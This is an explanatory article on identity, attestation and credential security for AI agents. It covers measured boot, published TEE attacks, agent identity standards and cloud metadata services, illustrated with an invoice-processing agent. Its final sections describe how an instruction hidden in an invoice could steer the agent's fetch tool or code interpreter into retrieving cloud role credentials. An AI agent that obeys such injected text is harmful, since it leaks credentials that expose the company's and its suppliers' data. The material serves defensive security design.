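Binding evidence to a connection is harder than the steps suggest. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) reports on attested TLS, which combines attestation with an encrypted connection. A team led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden tested seven ways of binding the two. None prevented a relay attack, in which the client verifies a legitimate server but encrypts its data to a malicious one. The flaw affected Meta's Private Processing system for WhatsApp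 and Edgeless Systems' Contrast. The protocol focused on checking whether the software was intact and did too little to verify which server the client had reached.

A manufacturer's endorsement is similarly limited because it covers every genuine chip of that type. Birkholz and colleagues give the example of a company that wants only its own laptops on its network, not every healthy laptop from the same maker. The vault likewise has to verify that the machine belongs to the company, which the chip's certificate alone does not establish.

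Hardware attestation also leaves one stored secret, the attestation key. If the factory generates this key outside the chip, it has to deliver the key securely, and the keys that protect that delivery have to be delivered securely too. RFC 9334 describes this problem as recursive, and the company had the same problem with its vaults. If the chip generates its own key, the problem is easier, because the factory only has to record the right public key. Either way, the secret is in hardware, where it can't be copied into an agent's logs or prompts.

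### Measured boot

A computer starts in stages. A small program in read-only memory loads a bootloader, which loads the operating system's kernel, which starts everything else. In measured boot, each stage measures the next before running it. A tampered bootloader could report a false measurement of the kernel, but the read-only program has already measured the bootloader.

The TPM, the security chip that SPIRE can use to identify a machine, keeps these measurements in registers. Software can't write a chosen value into a boot register. It can only submit a measurement, and the TPM then computes

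new value = H(old value || measurement)

where || means joining two pieces of data end to end. The register returns to its starting value only when the machine restarts.

To illustrate the effect, suppose a toy hash joins two two-digit numbers and keeps the remainder after division by 97. The register starts at 00, the approved bootloader's measurement is 17 and the kernel's is 42.

| What the machine measures | First update | Second update |
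|---|---|---|
| Bootloader 17, then kernel 42 | 0017 → 17 | 1742 → 93 |
| Kernel 42, then bootloader 17 | 0042 → 42 | 4217 → 46 |
| Altered bootloader 18, then kernel 42 | 0018 → 18 | 1842 → 96 |

A verifier that accepts only 93 rejects the other two results. The altered bootloader changes the result even though the kernel is approved. Order also matters, because a program that ran before the component meant to check it may not have been checked.

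A remainder is much too weak for real use. After the altered bootloader had brought the register to 96, an attacker could submit another measurement of 96. Since 9696 leaves a remainder of 93, the register would then hold the expected value. With a real hash function such as SHA-256, nobody knows a practical way to find a measurement that does this.

The register holds a single number, so the machine normally also sends a log of the individual measurements. The verifier repeats the calculation from the log and compares the result with the signed register. If the kernel measures the invoice agent's image, the log can cover that image as well as the kernel.

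Birkholz and colleagues point out that another component has to give a TPM its measurements, so the verifier must trust the first program in the chain without evidence from an earlier one. Measured boot also does not stop an administrator from reading the invoice agent's memory once the machine is running.

### Confidential virtual machines and enclaves

Confidential computing is meant to protect a workload even from the cloud provider that runs it. The processor sets aside a protected area for sensitive code, called a trusted execution environment. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (2026) explains that this environment can also prove to someone who cannot inspect the machine that it is running the expected program.

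An enclave, such as one created with Intel's SGX, protects one application or part of one. A confidential virtual machine protects a whole operating system and the programs on it, so the invoice agent's container can run there with little change. Intel's version is TDX and AMD's is SEV-SNP. Both are designed to keep out the hypervisor, the program that runs virtual machines on a physical server. According to XCA's *Mior* (2026), SEV-SNP encrypts memory to keep it secret and uses a table of who owns each memory page to prevent tampering.

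When a confidential virtual machine starts, the platform records its initial contents as a launch measurement, which serves as *M* in the exchange. The customer now relies on the chip's manufacturer, and much less on the cloud provider.

*Who Governs the Machine?* (2026) points out that an agent can present a correctly issued SVID while running a compromised model on tampered infrastructure. SPIRE would have identified the right pod, account and image based on what the operating system reported. A launch measurement lets a verifier check the layers underneath as well.

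### Releasing a key only to approved software

Attestation is most useful when it controls the release of a secret. The company's vault could hold the payment key and release it only to a harness with the approved measurement. Once the verifier accepts the evidence, the vault encrypts the payment key with *pk* and sends it, and only the harness that holds *sk* can decrypt it. If an operator adds a line to the harness, *M* changes and the vault will not release the payment key.

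The virtual machine's image then contains no secret, so someone who steals a copy can't use it to unlock anything. RFC 9334 describes the same arrangement for a manufacturer that ships an encrypted machine-learning model inside its devices. A service releases the decryption key only to a protected environment that passes attestation, which can keep the model hidden even from the customer who owns the device. *Disk encryption using attestation for Confidential VMs* (Vara Larsen, 2026) applies attestation to virtual machine disks. The host controls the storage that holds the disk, and nobody is there to type a passphrase when the machine starts, so the machine obtains the disk key by attesting.

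Every release of the invoice agent has a new measurement, which the company has to add to the approved list before the new version can draft a payment. The company must also remove old measurements, or an operator could start an old version with a flaw the company has since fixed and still receive the key. Anyone who can edit the list can approve their own program without attacking the chip, much as anyone who can write SPIRE's registration entries can hand out its identities.

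After the release, the payment key is in the harness's memory. If the approved harness contains a debugging statement that prints credentials, it will print the key, and the measurement will still match.

### What a measurement can cover in an agent

A verifier can use a hash only if it has an approved value to compare it with. When the invoice agent launches, the company can therefore check only what it has approved hashes for.

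| Part of the agent | Can a launch measurement cover it? | What the measurement leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Harness and container image | Yes | Flaws in the approved code |
| Model weights | Yes, if the model runs on the attested machine | What the model will produce |
| System prompt | Yes | Whether the model follows it |
| Tool list and local tool code | Yes | What a remote tool does or returns |
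| Invoices, retrieved documents, later conversation | No | Everything about them |

A hash of the model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, would improve on current practice. Otsuka and colleagues note that a model card, the usual document describing a model, gives no cryptographic guarantee that the deployed model is the one it describes. But the invoice agent calls a model hosted on the provider's machines, so the company's own evidence cannot cover the weights. The provider would have to attest its servers too.

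The harness could log a hash of every invoice as it arrives, so that an auditor could later establish what the agent had read. But a new invoice has no reference value, so the verifier could not tell an honest invoice from one written to manipulate the model after launch. Even with harmless documents, the hash of the weights doesn't determine the output because, as Otsuka and colleagues point out, the same weights can produce different outputs from the same input.

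If a supplier's agent runs proprietary code and attests itself to the company, the company sees only a hash that it can't interpret. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes having an auditor inspect the code and tie the audit to its hash, so that the company can check that the running program is the audited one without seeing the source. The strength of this evidence depends on the quality of the audit. Zero-knowledge proofs can also show that a piece of code has some property without revealing the code, but the survey finds that they don't show that a live agent is running it.

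### Published designs for attested agents

*Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026) follows the table closely. Just before the agent's model runs, a monitor compares the model, the code of each approved tool and a SHA-256 hash of the system prompt with values recorded during the agent's setup. Any mismatch stops the request. The paper tests this in a simulation where the monitor and the agent share one process. The simulation did not measure the program's binary, the container or the host, and nothing signed the results. The design also does not check agents further along a chain of requests. The tests therefore cover the logic of the comparison but do not show that a remote company could rely on it.

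Sharma (2026), in *Ethical Hyper-Velocity (EHV)*, ties the credentials from the previous section to hardware evidence. Each agent receives an SVID, then a short-lived token for one class of action. The token is bound to the enclave's measurement, so another process on a compromised host can't reuse it. Remote attestation takes 200 milliseconds or more, too long to repeat for every word the model produces, so the system attests periodically, every 60 seconds in Sharma's medical example. Between attestations, a filter inside the enclave prevents the model from producing any action that a written grammar doesn't allow.

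In this design, the filter runs in protected memory while the model runs on a graphics processor that Sharma treats as untrusted. Sharma checked the rules with a model checker, a program that explores every state a simplified system can reach. The checker generated 1,738 states, 324 of them distinct, and found no violation. Sharma leaves measurements on real SEV-SNP hardware to future work. Sharma also states that the system will carry out a harmful action and record it as compliant if the action satisfies the grammar. For example, a payment draft to a fraudster's account has the same form as one to a supplier.

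Other designs change what the evidence covers:

- *Who Governs the Machine?* describes the Trusted Agent Platform, which puts several agents in one confidential virtual machine and combines the measurements of all the parties involved into a single attested identity.

- *Binding Agent ID* (2025) treats the program's binary as the agent's identity and uses zero-knowledge proofs to show that this binary, with its approved configuration, produced a given result. It adds a biometric check on the person operating the agent and a blockchain record of identities. The authors built a complete prototype. The proofs cover the execution itself, so they can address the gap that *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* found in proofs about code alone.

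- *Attestation is All You Need* (2026) presents AEGIS, a design for agents on high-performance computing clusters. It attests whether an agent's observed actions stay within limits derived from the job somebody authorised, and it looks for patterns across agents on the same cluster.

AEGIS comes closest to covering behaviour after launch, and it cites earlier work arguing that attestation should consider how a program runs as well as how it started. But someone first has to translate the agent's job into limits. For the invoice agent, "draft payments to known suppliers" is easy to express as a limit, but "pay only what the company really owes" is not.

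### Published failures of the hardware

All these designs assume that the chip's evidence is genuine. Since 2025, academic teams have repeatedly shown in laboratories that someone in control of the server can forge that evidence. In most of the attacks, the attacker needs physical access to fit a small device between the processor and its memory.

| Attack | Access required | Guarantee affected | Vendors' replies |
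|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap (2025) | Physical | Secrecy of SGX memory | Intel: out of scope |
| Battering RAM (2025) | Physical | Protection of memory on Intel and AMD | Intel: out of scope |
| TEE.fail (2025) | Physical | Secrecy of memory and of attestation keys | Intel and AMD: out of scope |
| DDRop (2026) | Control of the server's software and brief physical access | Integrity of memory; on TDX, also of the launch measurement | Researchers informed Intel and AMD before publication |
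| Mior (2026) | Control of the hypervisor and start-up firmware, and an attached device | Secrecy and integrity of SEV-SNP memory; attestation reports | AMD: firmware updates |
| Skyfall (2026) | Control of the hypervisor | Secrecy of data in SEV-SNP machines | AMD: processor and firmware updates |

The equipment is cheap. The Hacker News put the cost of the Battering RAM device at $50, and the parts for DDRop cost $159. WireTap and Battering RAM worked on an older type of memory, but TEE.fail extended such attacks to the DDR5 memory in current servers. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) lists the fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon Scalable and Xeon 6 processors as affected.

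TEE.fail did the most damage to attestation itself. According to SecurityWeek, an attacker can use it to extract attestation keys, which also undermines the confidential-computing mode of Nvidia's graphics processors. Anyone with a chip's *ak* can compute *s* for any measurement. The verifier would receive a valid certificate, a fresh nonce and an approved *M*, even if the approved program had never run.

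Intel replied that it still considers such physical attacks out of scope after the research. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) gives the same reason for planning no mitigations. Nvidia also acknowledged the problem, according to Cybersecurity Help's *TEE.Fail attack exposes secrets in Intel and AMD secure enclaves*. A vendor may still mitigate an attack it considers out of scope. AMD placed another physical attack outside its threat model but released mitigations for it, starting in December 2025, according to its *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution*.

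*DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) disputes that physical access is a remote concern, since customers buy confidential computing to protect themselves from the provider. The attack needs one short visit, after which the attacker works entirely through software. A technician could make that visit, somebody could tamper with the server during delivery, or the authorities could compel access. On TDX, the team gave a malicious virtual machine the launch measurement of a legitimate one, and it passed attestation. A vault that relied on this evidence would send the malicious machine the payment key. TDX has a stronger integrity mode that protects other customers' machines from tampering, but it does not prevent this forgery. The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) describes DDRop as the first attack of its kind to break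 the integrity of an up-to-date TDX system rather than only read its data.

Mior doesn't require tampering with the memory hardware. The ETH Zurich researchers who developed it call it software-only, although it uses a device attached to the server, such as a graphics card. They also obtained valid attestation reports for a malicious virtual machine. AMD's threat model for SEV-SNP explicitly treats the start-up firmware as untrusted, so the company can't call this attack out of scope. According to The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026), AMD lists a 12 August fix for the security processor's firmware and planned to send server makers the wider firmware update in December. The researchers tested one Zen 5 processor and consider the two previous generations potentially affected.

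A team from ETH Zurich and Google used Skyfall to recover a disk-encryption key from a test machine. Services release this kind of secret after a successful attestation, so Skyfall matters for key release even though it doesn't forge anything. AMD's processor update for Skyfall has the same August date, and the company scheduled the accompanying firmware for November.

Software updates can fix Mior and Skyfall, but TEE.fail and Battering RAM exploit a weakness in the memory encryption built into the processor. *TEE Anchor* (2026) concludes that waiting for robust hardware fixes is currently unrealistic. An earlier version of SGX for consumer computers resisted this class of attack, but Intel discontinued it, partly because the protection slowed the machine down.

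Meanwhile, a verifier can be stricter about which chips it accepts. *TEE Anchor* proposes endorsement by an organisation as a defence against physical attacks. RFC 9334 describes a similar arrangement, in which the owner of a group of machines endorses only those machines, so a key stolen from a chip elsewhere is useless. This suits a company with its own locked server room, but the invoice agent runs on a rented machine. The cloud provider is best placed to vouch for where that machine is and who has physical access to it, yet confidential computing was supposed to remove the need to trust the provider.

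## Is an AI agent just another workload?

SPIRE and hardware attestation produce evidence about a program running on a machine. That is usually enough for a database, because people use its name to mean the running program. An AI agent is harder to define. The invoice agent's harness can run with a new prompt tomorrow, work for two clerks at once, or hand part of a job to a second agent it creates while running. The company has to decide which of these changes should require a new name.

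### What the name could refer to

The name `invoice-agent` could refer to the deployment, which is the agent as the company installed it, however many copies are running. It could instead refer to one running copy, or to a particular combination of model and prompt. A narrower name could cover a session, in which the agent works for one member of staff, or a sub-agent, which the main agent creates for part of a task. The choice matters in four common situations:

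| The name refers to | Restart | Changed prompt | Two users in one process | Sub-agent created mid-task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A deployment | Same name | Same name | One name for both | Uses the main agent's name |
| A running copy | New name | Same name until the copy restarts | One name for both | Uses the main agent's name if it shares the process |
| A model and prompt version | Same name | New name | One name for both | New name if its prompt differs |
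| A session for one user | Same name if the session resumes | Same name | Two names | Uses the session's name |
| A sub-agent | New name unless the harness restores it | Same name until the sub-agent ends | Two names if each user has a separate sub-agent | New name |

If each running copy of an agent had its own name, a routine restart could cut off its access. Kubernetes might restart the invoice agent's container, and the new copy would query the database under a name that has no permissions. The SPIFFE ID `spiffe://example.org/ns/finance/sa/invoice-agent` avoids this because it contains only a namespace and a service account, so every copy shares it. An investigator then needs a separate instance number in the log to tell which copy drafted a payment.

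Editing an agent's prompt can change its behaviour without changing its identity. If a developer edits the system prompt so that the agent accepts invoices without an order number, an agent identified by its deployment name keeps all its permissions. If it were identified by a version name, it would have no permissions until somebody reviewed the new prompt, even if the developer had only corrected a typo. The company can get most of the benefit of version names by keeping the stable name and adding the image's fingerprint to the agent's registration entry. This works only if the prompt is part of the image, because a prompt that the harness downloads at start-up doesn't affect the fingerprint.

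Two clerks may share a process although only one of them is allowed to see payroll invoices. Their requests reach the database under the same name, so it relies on the harness to keep them apart. South found no popular protocol for agents shared by people with different permissions. Similarly, a sub-agent that the invoice agent creates to summarise a long contract doesn't need to draft payments, but if it runs in the same process, it can use the same SVID.

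The platform can't attest every kind of name, because an operating system can tell processes apart but not sessions or sub-agents within one process. If the harness writes a session number into a request, the database can't independently verify it. The company can give a sub-agent an attested name by starting it in a separate container under a separate service account, but that takes longer than making another call to the model. In practice, the company does best to have the platform attest the deployment's name and to record the version, user and task in other fields.

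### The case that agents are workloads

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) is working on a document that takes roughly this approach. In *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization*, Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues (2026) define an agent as a kind of workload, which needs a name and credentials for the same reason other workloads do. They argue that many agent projects are reinventing existing mechanisms in isolation and may end up with incompatible systems.

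Their model is called the Agent Identity Management System, or AIMS. Despite the name, it is a list of functions that any mix of products can perform, and each layer depends on those below it:

| Layer, from the bottom up | What it does for the invoice agent | Existing standard |
|---|---|---|
| Identifier | Gives it a name unique within the trust domain | WIMSE identifier, such as a SPIFFE ID |
| Credentials | Tie the name to a cryptographic key | X.509-SVID or a WIMSE token |
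| Provisioning | Checks the agent and its surroundings, then issues and renews credentials | SPIFFE |
| Authentication | Proves the name to the database or model provider | Mutual TLS or signed requests |
| Authorisation | Determines what it may do | OAuth |
| Monitoring and remediation | Records its actions and reduces its access when the risk changes | OpenID Shared Signals Framework |

At every layer, policy sets the rules and compliance checks the records against them. The IETF's Workload Identity in Multi-System Environments (WIMSE) working group is responsible for the identifiers in the bottom layer.

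AIMS requires every agent to have exactly one WIMSE identifier, which must stay the same for the lifetime of the workload identity because permissions and audit records refer to it. When the invoice agent works for a clerk, its access token identifies the agent in one field and the clerk in another, and the audit record must contain both. If two clerks share an agent process, their tokens identify the same agent but different clerks.

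AIMS has no rule on whether a new prompt makes a new agent. Before issuing or renewing a credential, the system can examine the agent's software, configuration and environment, and the results can affect which identifier the agent gets and how long its credential lasts. But AIMS requires no particular check. It also doesn't settle how to treat sub-agents. A sub-agent consults a model and uses tools like any other agent, but it may not count as a workload if it shares a process with the main agent.

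Supporters can point to services that already work this way. According to IETF's *WIMSE Interim* (2026), the minutes of a 3 June meeting, the authors cited OpenAI, Anthropic and Snowflake, which all offer workload identity federation. IDPro's *Assembly Required*, an essay by one of the authors, argues that the necessary standards exist but developers lack a guide to assembling them.

The draft went from individual proposal to working-group document in about six months. Kasselman and three colleagues, from Defakto Security, AWS, Zscaler and Ping Identity, published the first version in March 2026. Engineers from OpenAI and Okta joined later. The slides for the IETF's 125th meeting, *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization*, left open whether an existing group or a new one should take on the work. Participants in the June meeting largely supported it, but the chairs held back a call for adoption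 because the group had other documents to finish. By 9 September the group had adopted the draft as a starting text under the name draft-ietf-wimse-aims, though adoption does not make it a standard.

The version of 6 July, the last under the old name, doesn't cover the format of policies, the criteria for compliance, or how to turn a plain-language job description into a list of permissions, all of which a company would need. Yaron Sheffer, a co-author of the JSON Web Token guidance, had reviewed an earlier version in June (reproduced in Bu, 2026, *Re: Review of draft-klrc-aiagent-auth*). Sheffer supported the work but asked when a workload identity is enough without OAuth, and how long a company should keep an agent's identifier on record after retiring the agent. The July version includes Sheffer's rule that the model must have no access to credentials, but it still describes only how to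 issue and renew credentials, with no phase for retiring an agent.

### What a workload identifier leaves out

South objects that a workload identity establishes what is running but not how it will behave. South proposes adding the agent's model, version and capabilities to its identity, so that a service can be more cautious with riskier agents. AIMS allows such attributes in a credential, and South expects companies to adopt this "enhanced service account" first. The payment service could use these fields to refuse an outdated model, but not to predict how the agent will respond to a misleading invoice. No identifier could make that prediction possible, so the objection is really to treating a verified name as a reason to trust the agent's decisions.

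South's other objection, that outsiders must be able to verify an agent's identity, is harder to answer. SPIRE can identify the invoice agent because the company controls the cluster where the agent runs. A supplier can't see into that cluster. The supplier can already check the agent's certificate with the company's public keys, but it can't check how carefully the company decides which programs receive those certificates.

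Sheffer's review raises a related problem with agents that a company buys or rents from a vendor. The company may be unable to attest such an agent, give it a credential, or control when its identity ends. Sheffer considers workload identity a good fit for software that an organisation builds and runs itself, but a much poorer fit for a marketplace of rented agents. The July version gives no guidance on rented agents.

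A workload identifier may also omit the agent's owner. Ni and Liu (2026), in *WIMSE Applicability for AI Agents*, propose a dual-identity credential that contains the names and public keys of both the agent and its owner. In one of their examples, a campus network may give guest access or none to an agent that can prove only its own name. If the agent's credential also shows that it represents Alice in research and development, the network can give it her department's access.

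The identity server needs the owner's signature before it issues this credential, and Ni and Liu describe three ways to get it. The owner can sign the agent's request in advance, which works offline but exposes the owner to deceptive requests from a compromised agent. A gateway under the owner's control can inspect and sign every request. This suits a large company, but an attacker who takes over the gateway can forge approval for any agent behind it. Alternatively, the server can contact the owner itself and issue nothing until the owner replies. For each method, the server must already have a genuine copy of the owner's public key, and Ni and Liu leave its delivery out of scope.

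AIMS puts the user in the access token instead, and the two approaches can work together. An agent's owner rarely changes, while the person it is working for may change every minute. The invoice agent's credential could name the finance department as owner, and each access token could name the clerk the agent is working for.

*SoulAuth* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) proposes a permanent identity for agents that outlast their software. If the company moves the invoice agent to another cloud, with a new model, new keys and a new SPIFFE ID, the agent keeps the same permanent identity. Credentials, sessions and running programs are linked to that identity, but none of them can replace it. Nobody may reassign it after the agent retires, and later changes must not alter which agent the log records as responsible for a past action. The paper reserves this identity for agents that have to authenticate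 in their own right over a long period, so a program that exists for a single request doesn't need one.

Workload identity already does part of this, because a deployment's SPIFFE ID survives restarts and new keys. Wang and colleagues regard the two as compatible: the workload identity shows what is running now, and the permanent identity shows which long-lived agent it belongs to. But their design adds a record that attackers may target. Someone who attaches their own key to the invoice agent's identity can authenticate with a valid signature, and the log will attribute their actions to the invoice agent. Somebody also has to decide that the program in the new cloud is still the same agent, because no measurement can establish that. The first public release of SoulAuth only partly follows the rules Wang and colleagues set. One gap is in tying past events to the permanent identity, which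 is one of the main reasons to have it.

### How Google and Microsoft name agents

Google derives an agent's identifier from the cloud resource that hosts it. If the company redeploys the invoice agent, the agent gets a new identifier, even if its code and prompt are identical. The company then has to grant the permissions again, and an auditor has to know that two identifiers in the log refer to what the finance staff consider one agent. But a replacement can't inherit old permissions by accident. If somebody changes the prompt without redeploying the agent, the identifier stays the same.

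Microsoft Entra Agent ID separates a blueprint, which describes a kind of agent, from the identities that a company makes from it. A company with three subsidiaries could use one blueprint to make an invoice-agent identity for each subsidiary, with different permissions for each. The payment service could then tell the subsidiaries apart, and an administrator could still find every agent of that kind. The company still has to choose how many identities to make. If two clerks use the same identity, the payment service again needs a separate field to tell the clerks apart.

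Google's identifier is tied to something the platform can observe directly. Microsoft's arrangement is closer to how a company thinks about its agents, but it probably depends more on administrators to keep the identities matched to what is running. Neither alone gives a separate identifier to a sub-agent inside the same process. South counts Entra Agent ID among several new products that let companies approve and audit agents much as they do staff accounts, and warns that these products do not yet work well together.

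### NIST's project

NIST has asked the same questions but has not yet settled them. Its concept paper of 5 February 2026, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and Artificial Intelligence Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher et al.), invited comments until 2 April. According to Biometric Update's *NIST concept paper explores identity and authorization controls for AI agents*, the paper asked what metadata should define an agent's identity and whether that identity should persist or be tied to a specific task. Identiverse's conference listing *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* reports that the paper drew more than 600 formal responses.

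NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE) plans to follow the concept paper with a demonstration project. The project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, uses SI (Super Intelligence) where the paper uses AI, and lists the status as "Soliciting Comments". The centre has released a summary of the responses on a new online hub and now reviews feedback on a rolling basis, with no deadline. It intends to use the feedback in a draft project description.

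Fisher and Galluzzo's post, based partly on those comments, gives some idea of where NIST is heading. They recommend SPIFFE and OAuth for agents inside companies and name WIMSE as an emerging addition. The harder cases, in their view, are agents that run under a person's own account and consumer agents that no company manages.

### Agents under a person's own account

Many people run an agent on their own computer under their own login. If a finance clerk does this, the operating system attributes every file the agent opens and every command it runs to her. SPIRE's Unix plug-in would report the same user and group for the agent as for her spreadsheet program. NIST warns that such an agent can impersonate the user and has all the user's access. This kind of agent is also hard to include in a central list of agents.

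The company can give the agent a separate account or container on the clerk's computer, so that the operating system can distinguish the agent from the clerk. NIST recommends a hardened harness and suggests that a tightly controlled container could limit what the agent can reach. At the June meeting of the WIMSE group, Yaroslav Rosomakho, who co-wrote AIMS, suggested that a company's device-management software could supply evidence about the computer's condition. These measures are weaker on a laptop than in a cluster if the clerk has administrator rights, because she could change the agent's software or read its credentials.

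An agent that operates a web browser is even harder to identify. It clicks through pages where the clerk is already logged in, so a website can hardly tell its actions from hers. South describes a proposal, Web Bot Auth, in which the agent signs its web requests to prove which agent platform they come from. A website could then admit agents from trusted platforms and block anonymous bots. The signature doesn't show whether the clerk authorised a particular purchase or payment.

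NIST reports that the FIDO Alliance, an industry group that develops alternatives to passwords, is looking at ways to bind an agent's credentials to the identity of the consumer using it. This work is at an early stage. NIST expects people to keep sharing their own logins with agents unless the secure method is also easy.

### Agents that cross organisations

A supplier's own agent might contact the invoice agent to ask why a payment is late. Before the company discloses anything about the account, it needs to know that this agent acts on the supplier's behalf. South concludes that existing methods work well when one organisation manages the agent and all its tools, but have significant gaps when the agent uses another organisation's systems.

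An identifier alone doesn't solve the problem. Some Model Context Protocol servers let any program register itself and receive a client ID automatically. South points out that nothing links this ID to a developer or organisation, so the server can use it to recognise a returning client but not to identify who is responsible for that client.

A company and its regular supplier can exchange the public keys of their trust domains, and each can then verify the other's agents. The dual-identity credential that Ni and Liu propose would add a signature showing that the supplier approved this particular agent. Both methods require some arrangement with each supplier in advance.

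South also describes decentralised identifiers, which let an agent manage its own keys and prove its identity without a central provider. The invoice agent could use one to confirm that it was dealing with the same agent as last month, even if that agent had moved to another cloud. But anyone can create such an identifier and claim that it is the supplier's, so on first contact the company still needs a statement from the supplier, signed with a key the company already trusts, that the identifier belongs to the supplier's agent.

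## Why do cloud metadata services expose agents' credentials?

To open a cloud document store through federation, the invoice agent needs a SPIRE server, an issuer registered with the cloud and a rule for its role. Cloud providers offer a simpler method for software on their own machines. The provider started the machine and knows which customer it belongs to, so it can issue a credential without first asking for a signed token. The machine gets the credential from the metadata service, the same local address where a SPIRE agent on AWS finds its machine's identity document.

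On AWS, an administrator attaches a role to the machine, which might allow it to read the company's invoices, for example. AWS creates a temporary credential for that role and makes it available at the metadata address. Software on the machine fetches the credential, uses it to sign requests to the document store, and fetches a replacement before it expires. AWS's libraries do this automatically, so a developer may never see the credential. No key sits in a configuration file or a public repository, and a credential that ends up in a log stops working within hours.

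Nobody can reach the metadata service's address from the internet, so the service accepts any request as coming from the machine, without checking which process sent it. A SPIRE agent, by contrast, identifies the calling process before it answers. The metadata service would give the same credential to the invoice agent's harness, to a script the harness runs, and to an unrelated program on the same machine. An outsider can also get the credential by inducing any of these programs to send the request and pass on the reply.

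### Request forgery and the Capital One breach

Many web applications fetch addresses for users, for example to show a preview of a link. If the application accepts any address, an outsider can supply one that only the server can reach, such as the metadata service's. This is called server-side request forgery, or SSRF. The metadata service answers because the request comes from the server, and the application shows the response to the outsider. The application has become a confused deputy, a program tricked into using its legitimate authority for someone who lacks it.

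The best-known case is the 2019 breach of Capital One, a US bank that kept customer data on AWS. An intruder got in through a misconfigured firewall for web traffic and used the temporary credential of the firewall's role to copy files from the bank's storage. AWS told Senator Ron Wyden in August 2019 that it believed SSRF was one of the steps, and that the bank had probably given the role broader permissions than it intended. Capital One said the intruder obtained data on about 100 million people in the United States and 6 million in Canada, including some Social Security, Social Insurance and bank account numbers. A US banking regulator fined the bank $80 million in 2020, and a jury convicted a former Amazon engineer of the intrusion in 2022.

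The credential stolen from Capital One's firewall was temporary and came from the platform, as good practice recommended, but it lasted long enough for the intruder to copy the files. A firewall has little reason to read credit card applications, so a narrower role would probably have prevented most of the damage even with the same misconfiguration.

### What the second version changed

AWS released IMDSv2, the second version of its metadata service, in November 2019. In the original, IMDSv1, a single ordinary request returned the credential. With IMDSv2, the caller must first request a session token, using a different type of request from the one that fetches a web page, and then include the token in each later request. Trend Micro's *Require MMDSv2 for AgentCore Runtime* (2026), a configuration check for AWS customers, explains that most SSRF flaws don't let an attacker do this. A link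 preview, for example, lets an outsider choose the address but always sends the same type of request.

The session token shows only that the caller controls the method and headers of its requests, which an attacker working through a link preview usually doesn't. The header that SPIFFE requires on requests to the Workload API protects against the same kind of attack. The token doesn't identify the caller, because any program on the machine can request one, and it isn't a bootstrap secret, because nobody has to deliver it in advance.

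IMDSv2 also limits how many hops the reply carrying the session token can travel. Each network device that forwards the reply counts as a hop, and the reply is dropped once it reaches the limit. AWS's *FleetInstanceMetadataOptionsRequest* reference page gives a range of 1 to 64 hops and a default of 1. A program running directly on the machine's network can receive a reply with a limit of 1, but a container with its own virtual network is usually one hop further away, so the reply doesn't reach it. This keeps the machine's role from containers that shouldn't have it. Some companies raise the limit to 2 so that their containers can use the metadata service, but then the invoice agent's container and the one next to it can both get the token.

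IMDSv2 helps only if the machine rejects IMDSv1 requests. Unit 42 notes that ordinary AWS machines usually default to IMDSv2 but leave IMDSv1 enabled, so an attacker who can't meet IMDSv2's requirements will use IMDSv1 instead. A customer has to mark the session token as required to turn IMDSv1 off.

Neither change was designed to stop code already running on the machine, which can send any type of request and is usually close enough to receive the reply. This gap was tolerable for a web server, where running an outsider's code already counts as a serious breach, but many agents routinely run code that nobody has reviewed.

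### How an agent reaches the metadata service

Suppose the invoice agent has a tool that fetches web pages, so it can compare a supplier's bank details with those on the supplier's website. The model chooses the address, and the harness sends the request from the agent's machine. An attacker who hides an instruction in an invoice could try to make the model choose the metadata address instead. SSRF requires a programming flaw in a conventional application, but this tool is designed to fetch whatever address the model gives it. If the model does choose the metadata address, the reply, including the credential, goes into the model's input.

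A session token still helps if the tool can only fetch pages, but much less if the developer gives the agent a general-purpose network tool that lets the model choose the request type.

The invoice agent might also have a code interpreter, which runs programs the model has written, for example to add up a long invoice or reconcile a spreadsheet. If the interpreter runs on a machine with a role, its programs can read the role's credential just as the harness can. Unit 42 observes that arbitrary code can use either version of the metadata service, so in a code interpreter the older version only makes the credential easier to get and isn't a vulnerability in itself.

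| How a request reaches the metadata service | Does requiring a session token stop it? |
|---|---|
| An outsider exploits a link preview or similar flaw | Usually |
| Injected text steers a tool that only fetches pages | Usually |
| Injected text steers a general-purpose network tool | Not reliably |
| Injected text makes the model write and run a program | No |
| The company installs a hostile agent | No |

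### Amazon Bedrock AgentCore

Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is an AWS service for running agents, generally available since October 2025. It gives each user session its own microVM, a small virtual machine that AWS destroys when the session ends. Code inside the microVM cannot reach other customers' workloads. The agent gets credentials for its execution role, the cloud identity its runtime uses, from a metadata service in the microVM. This service closely resembles the one on ordinary AWS machines.

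AWS warns in its *Security best practices for AgentCore Runtime* that any code or actor inside the microVM can read the execution role's credentials from the metadata service. It presents this as part of the design and tells customers to choose the role's permissions accordingly. It also makes customers responsible for preventing prompt injection and securing any code that runs in the session.

The microVM isolates one session's memory and files from another's, but sessions can share an execution role. If the invoice agent's role can read every supplier's invoices, an attacker who obtains the credential in one clerk's session can read them all, including those meant only for another clerk. Destroying the microVM doesn't cancel a credential the attacker has already copied out of it.

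Unit 42 also found that AgentCore's metadata service answered requests without a session token, as IMDSv1 does, and reported this to AWS on 17 November 2025. If the agent's application had an SSRF flaw, an outsider could have obtained the agent's role credentials without running any code in the microVM. Unit 42 called this a critical security regression because AWS had addressed the same problem on its ordinary machines six years earlier.

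AWS made the session-token version the default for new agents on 14 February 2026, and every agent deployed since then accepts only that version, whether or not the customer had used AgentCore before. The date comes from Unit 42, which says AWS provided it; AWS's release notes for that month don't mention the change. Customers must turn off the old version on existing agents themselves, using a setting AWS provided. Trend Micro pointed out in March that AgentCore's web console didn't display this setting, so an administrator could easily overlook an old agent.

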